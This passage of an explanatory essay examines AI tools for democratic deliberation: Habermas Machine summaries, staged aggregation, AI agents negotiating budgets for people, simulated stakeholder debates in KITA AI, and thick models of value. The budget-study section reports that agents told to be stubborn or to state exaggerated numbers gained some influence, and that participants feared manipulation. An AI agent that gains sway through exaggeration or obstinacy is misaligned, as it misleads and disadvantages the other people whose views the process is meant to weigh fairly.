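The simplest way to combine statements is to ask a language model to summarise them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions about ten social questions and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority stances. It used another trained model as the judge, so its measurements may also be biased. The Habermas Machine, which has an explicit voting stage, has a better record with minorities, though the researchers measured it differently. This suggests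 that voting may protect small groups better than asking a model to be fair.

Combining people's statements into one unavoidably loses some of what they said. Five people who write 65 words each produce 325 words, and the machine's typical statement is 126 words long, so it has room for most of what they said. A thousand people produce 65,000 words, about the length of a novel. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that a statement which a thousand people endorse might be short and bland, and that nobody could easily check whether the model had invented some of the opinions in it.

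Their suggested remedy is to work in stages. A thousand residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table produces a statement. The machine combines the statements within each cluster of ten tables, then combines the ten results. People can inspect the statements at every stage. But if each stage follows its majority, a view can win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000 residents. This extreme case is unlikely because the machine usually writes statements that compromise between the two sides, but smaller distortions could accumulate in the same way.

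Organisers can select some of people's opinions instead of rewriting them, so that every statement in the result has an author who meant it. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways to do this, using questions such as what makes a protest appropriate, which drew 306 opinions from 307 participants. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes AI that discovers agreement among positions people have written from AI that generates the agreement itself, and warns that the second kind may replace deliberation instead of helping it. The warning seems right, but someone might need to combine Ada's plan for the volunteers with Cleo's piano, which a rule that only selects statements can never do.

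*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports a survey in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would summarise the contributions or aggregate the opinions. Having AI check facts did not put them off in the same way, though AI may well be worse at that task. The analysis was exploratory, but if the finding holds up, using AI to hear from more people could also change who takes part.

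### Sending an agent to the meeting

All these systems still need people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that faster mediation does not reduce that effort, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with 746 Americans in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*.

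Each participant tried three ways to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. In the first, an AI agent interviewed her and then argued for her in a discussion with other agents. In the second, she joined the discussion herself, alongside four agents playing other people. In both, a separate model redrafted the budget as the discussion went on. In the third, a single model interviewed her, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget.

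Most participants preferred to speak for themselves. When they compared the three processes on a scale from 1 to 10, direct participation averaged 7.6, agents 6.9 and the single model 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure matches the questionnaire participants filled in after each process, but the standardised effects imply 58 per cent when participants compared all three and only 40 per cent on ratings given during the process. The fairness result is firmer, since direct participation and agents did not differ significantly on fairness.

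People who participated directly were each the only human among bots, and one complained that it was hard to keep up. Nobody tried a meeting with other people. When the researchers asked participants to imagine one, they split evenly between attending it themselves and sending an agent.

The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people to learn what gives an agent influence. They measured how close the final budget came to the one each person wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20, 10 and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80.

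Agents told to write longer messages or to be less cooperative moved the budget closer to what their person wanted. So did agents that asked for specific numbers, though exaggerated numbers worked less well than honest ones. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence, and those that ran on Mistral Large had less. Arguing from logic rather than personal stories made no significant difference.

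By May's standard, this process violates anonymity, because the result changes if two people swap places in the speaking order or swap models. Organisers can draw the order by lot, as they did here, and give everyone the same model. Instructions are harder to equalise. If people learn that stubborn agents win, they will all send stubborn agents. Participants in the study preferred assertive agents, and one whose agent was more accommodating wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate such a system.

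In an earlier stage of the project, the researchers had agents draft written policies on how to govern swarms of AI agents. They ran 1,000 of these discussions, and every one ended at the earliest possible round because the simulated people were already satisfied. The researchers then switched to budgets to get some disagreement, since spending more of a fixed sum on one priority leaves less for others. A written policy can usually include something for everyone, so high approval for a group statement may show only that it avoided the question on which people differ.

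### Reporting disagreement and its reasons

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for policymakers that treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. A model proposes a list of people with a stake in a policy, each with a background and a set of values, and agents play these people in a structured debate. Every objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an agent that leaves an objection unanswered concedes the point. The system then reports which proposals survived, the reasons behind each position, and how each looks under several value systems.

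This preserves the differences that a consensus statement smooths over. But no real stakeholders take part, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that the results are not a consultation of the population. They give no figures on how well the debates match real ones, and they observe that later stages cannot recover a voice missing from the list. A minister who relies on the report would learn what a model expects a fisherman to say, and might feel that she no longer needs to ask fishermen themselves.

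*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing what such systems record about people, arguing that a preference ordering leaves out the reasons behind it. An ordering can show that one group ranks free speech above moderation and another ranks them the other way round, but not that the first group thinks free speech helps people find the truth or that the second is worried about human dignity. A dispute that people could argue about therefore looks like a difference in taste. Plain text can contain reasons, but it mixes them with slogans and passing moods.

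Their alternative is "thick models of value", which would record in a structured form what a person cares about and what supports it. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI assistant about health, and the assistant finds out that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. Such a record would have shown the trustees that Ben's support for the roof depended on the state of the rafters, so everyone could have seen whose vote the surveyor's report affected.

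This proposal addresses the loss of reasons more directly than any other here. Its designers say it is still mostly theoretical. Someone must also decide what counts as a value and what is only a craving or a fad, which gives that person some of the power that made discounting adaptive preferences dangerous. Edelman and colleagues reply that people who try to clean up preferences already make such judgements without admitting it. Even people who record their reasons perfectly may still disagree, and if they vote on the reasons one by one, the three judges' problem returns.

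### Where the counting went

Every one of these systems still combines many inputs into fewer outputs, and somebody chose how.

| System | Who writes the options | What selects among them | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | A model, from members' paragraphs | A majority rule, on predicted and then real rankings | How strongly members prefer one draft to another |
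| Generative social choice | A model, for groups of a set size | Predicted ratings and a proportional rule | Which statement should prevail |
| Agents in the budget study | A model, after hearing the agents | The same model's judgement | Any fixed weight for each person |
| KITA AI | Agents playing people whom a model proposed | Rules about unanswered objections | How many people hold each view |

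Supporters can fairly claim that these systems bring reasons back into collective choice. Participants' critiques improved the Habermas Machine's statements, and an option that only one person has thought of can reach the final text without her persuading anyone first. Bourdieu's complaint about who writes the question is somewhat weaker when people can answer in their own words, although the organisers still choose the topic.

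But a reason affects the Habermas Machine's result only if it changes which draft people are likely to prefer. The machine uses people's reasons to draft statements they are likely to support, without assessing whether those reasons are sound. A sound argument that nobody likes therefore has no more effect than it would in an ordinary election, and a popular mistake has no less.

The opposing claim, that these systems hide the count inside a model, fits the budget study best. Averaging everyone's preferred budgets would have given each person equal weight, and anyone could have checked the arithmetic. The model that wrote the budget had no stated formula, and researchers needed thousands of simulated discussions to discover that it favoured whoever spoke last. The claim fits the Habermas Machine least, at least as its designers tested it, because real people ranked the final drafts under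 a published rule. However, those people couldn't tell whether a better draft had lost in the simulated election.

Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the rankings the model has predicted for them, so they can correct mistakes. This would make the simulated election much easier to trust, at least in a small group. But it would also bring back most of the work the predictions were meant to save, because checking and correcting a ranking of 16 drafts amounts to filling in a ranked ballot.
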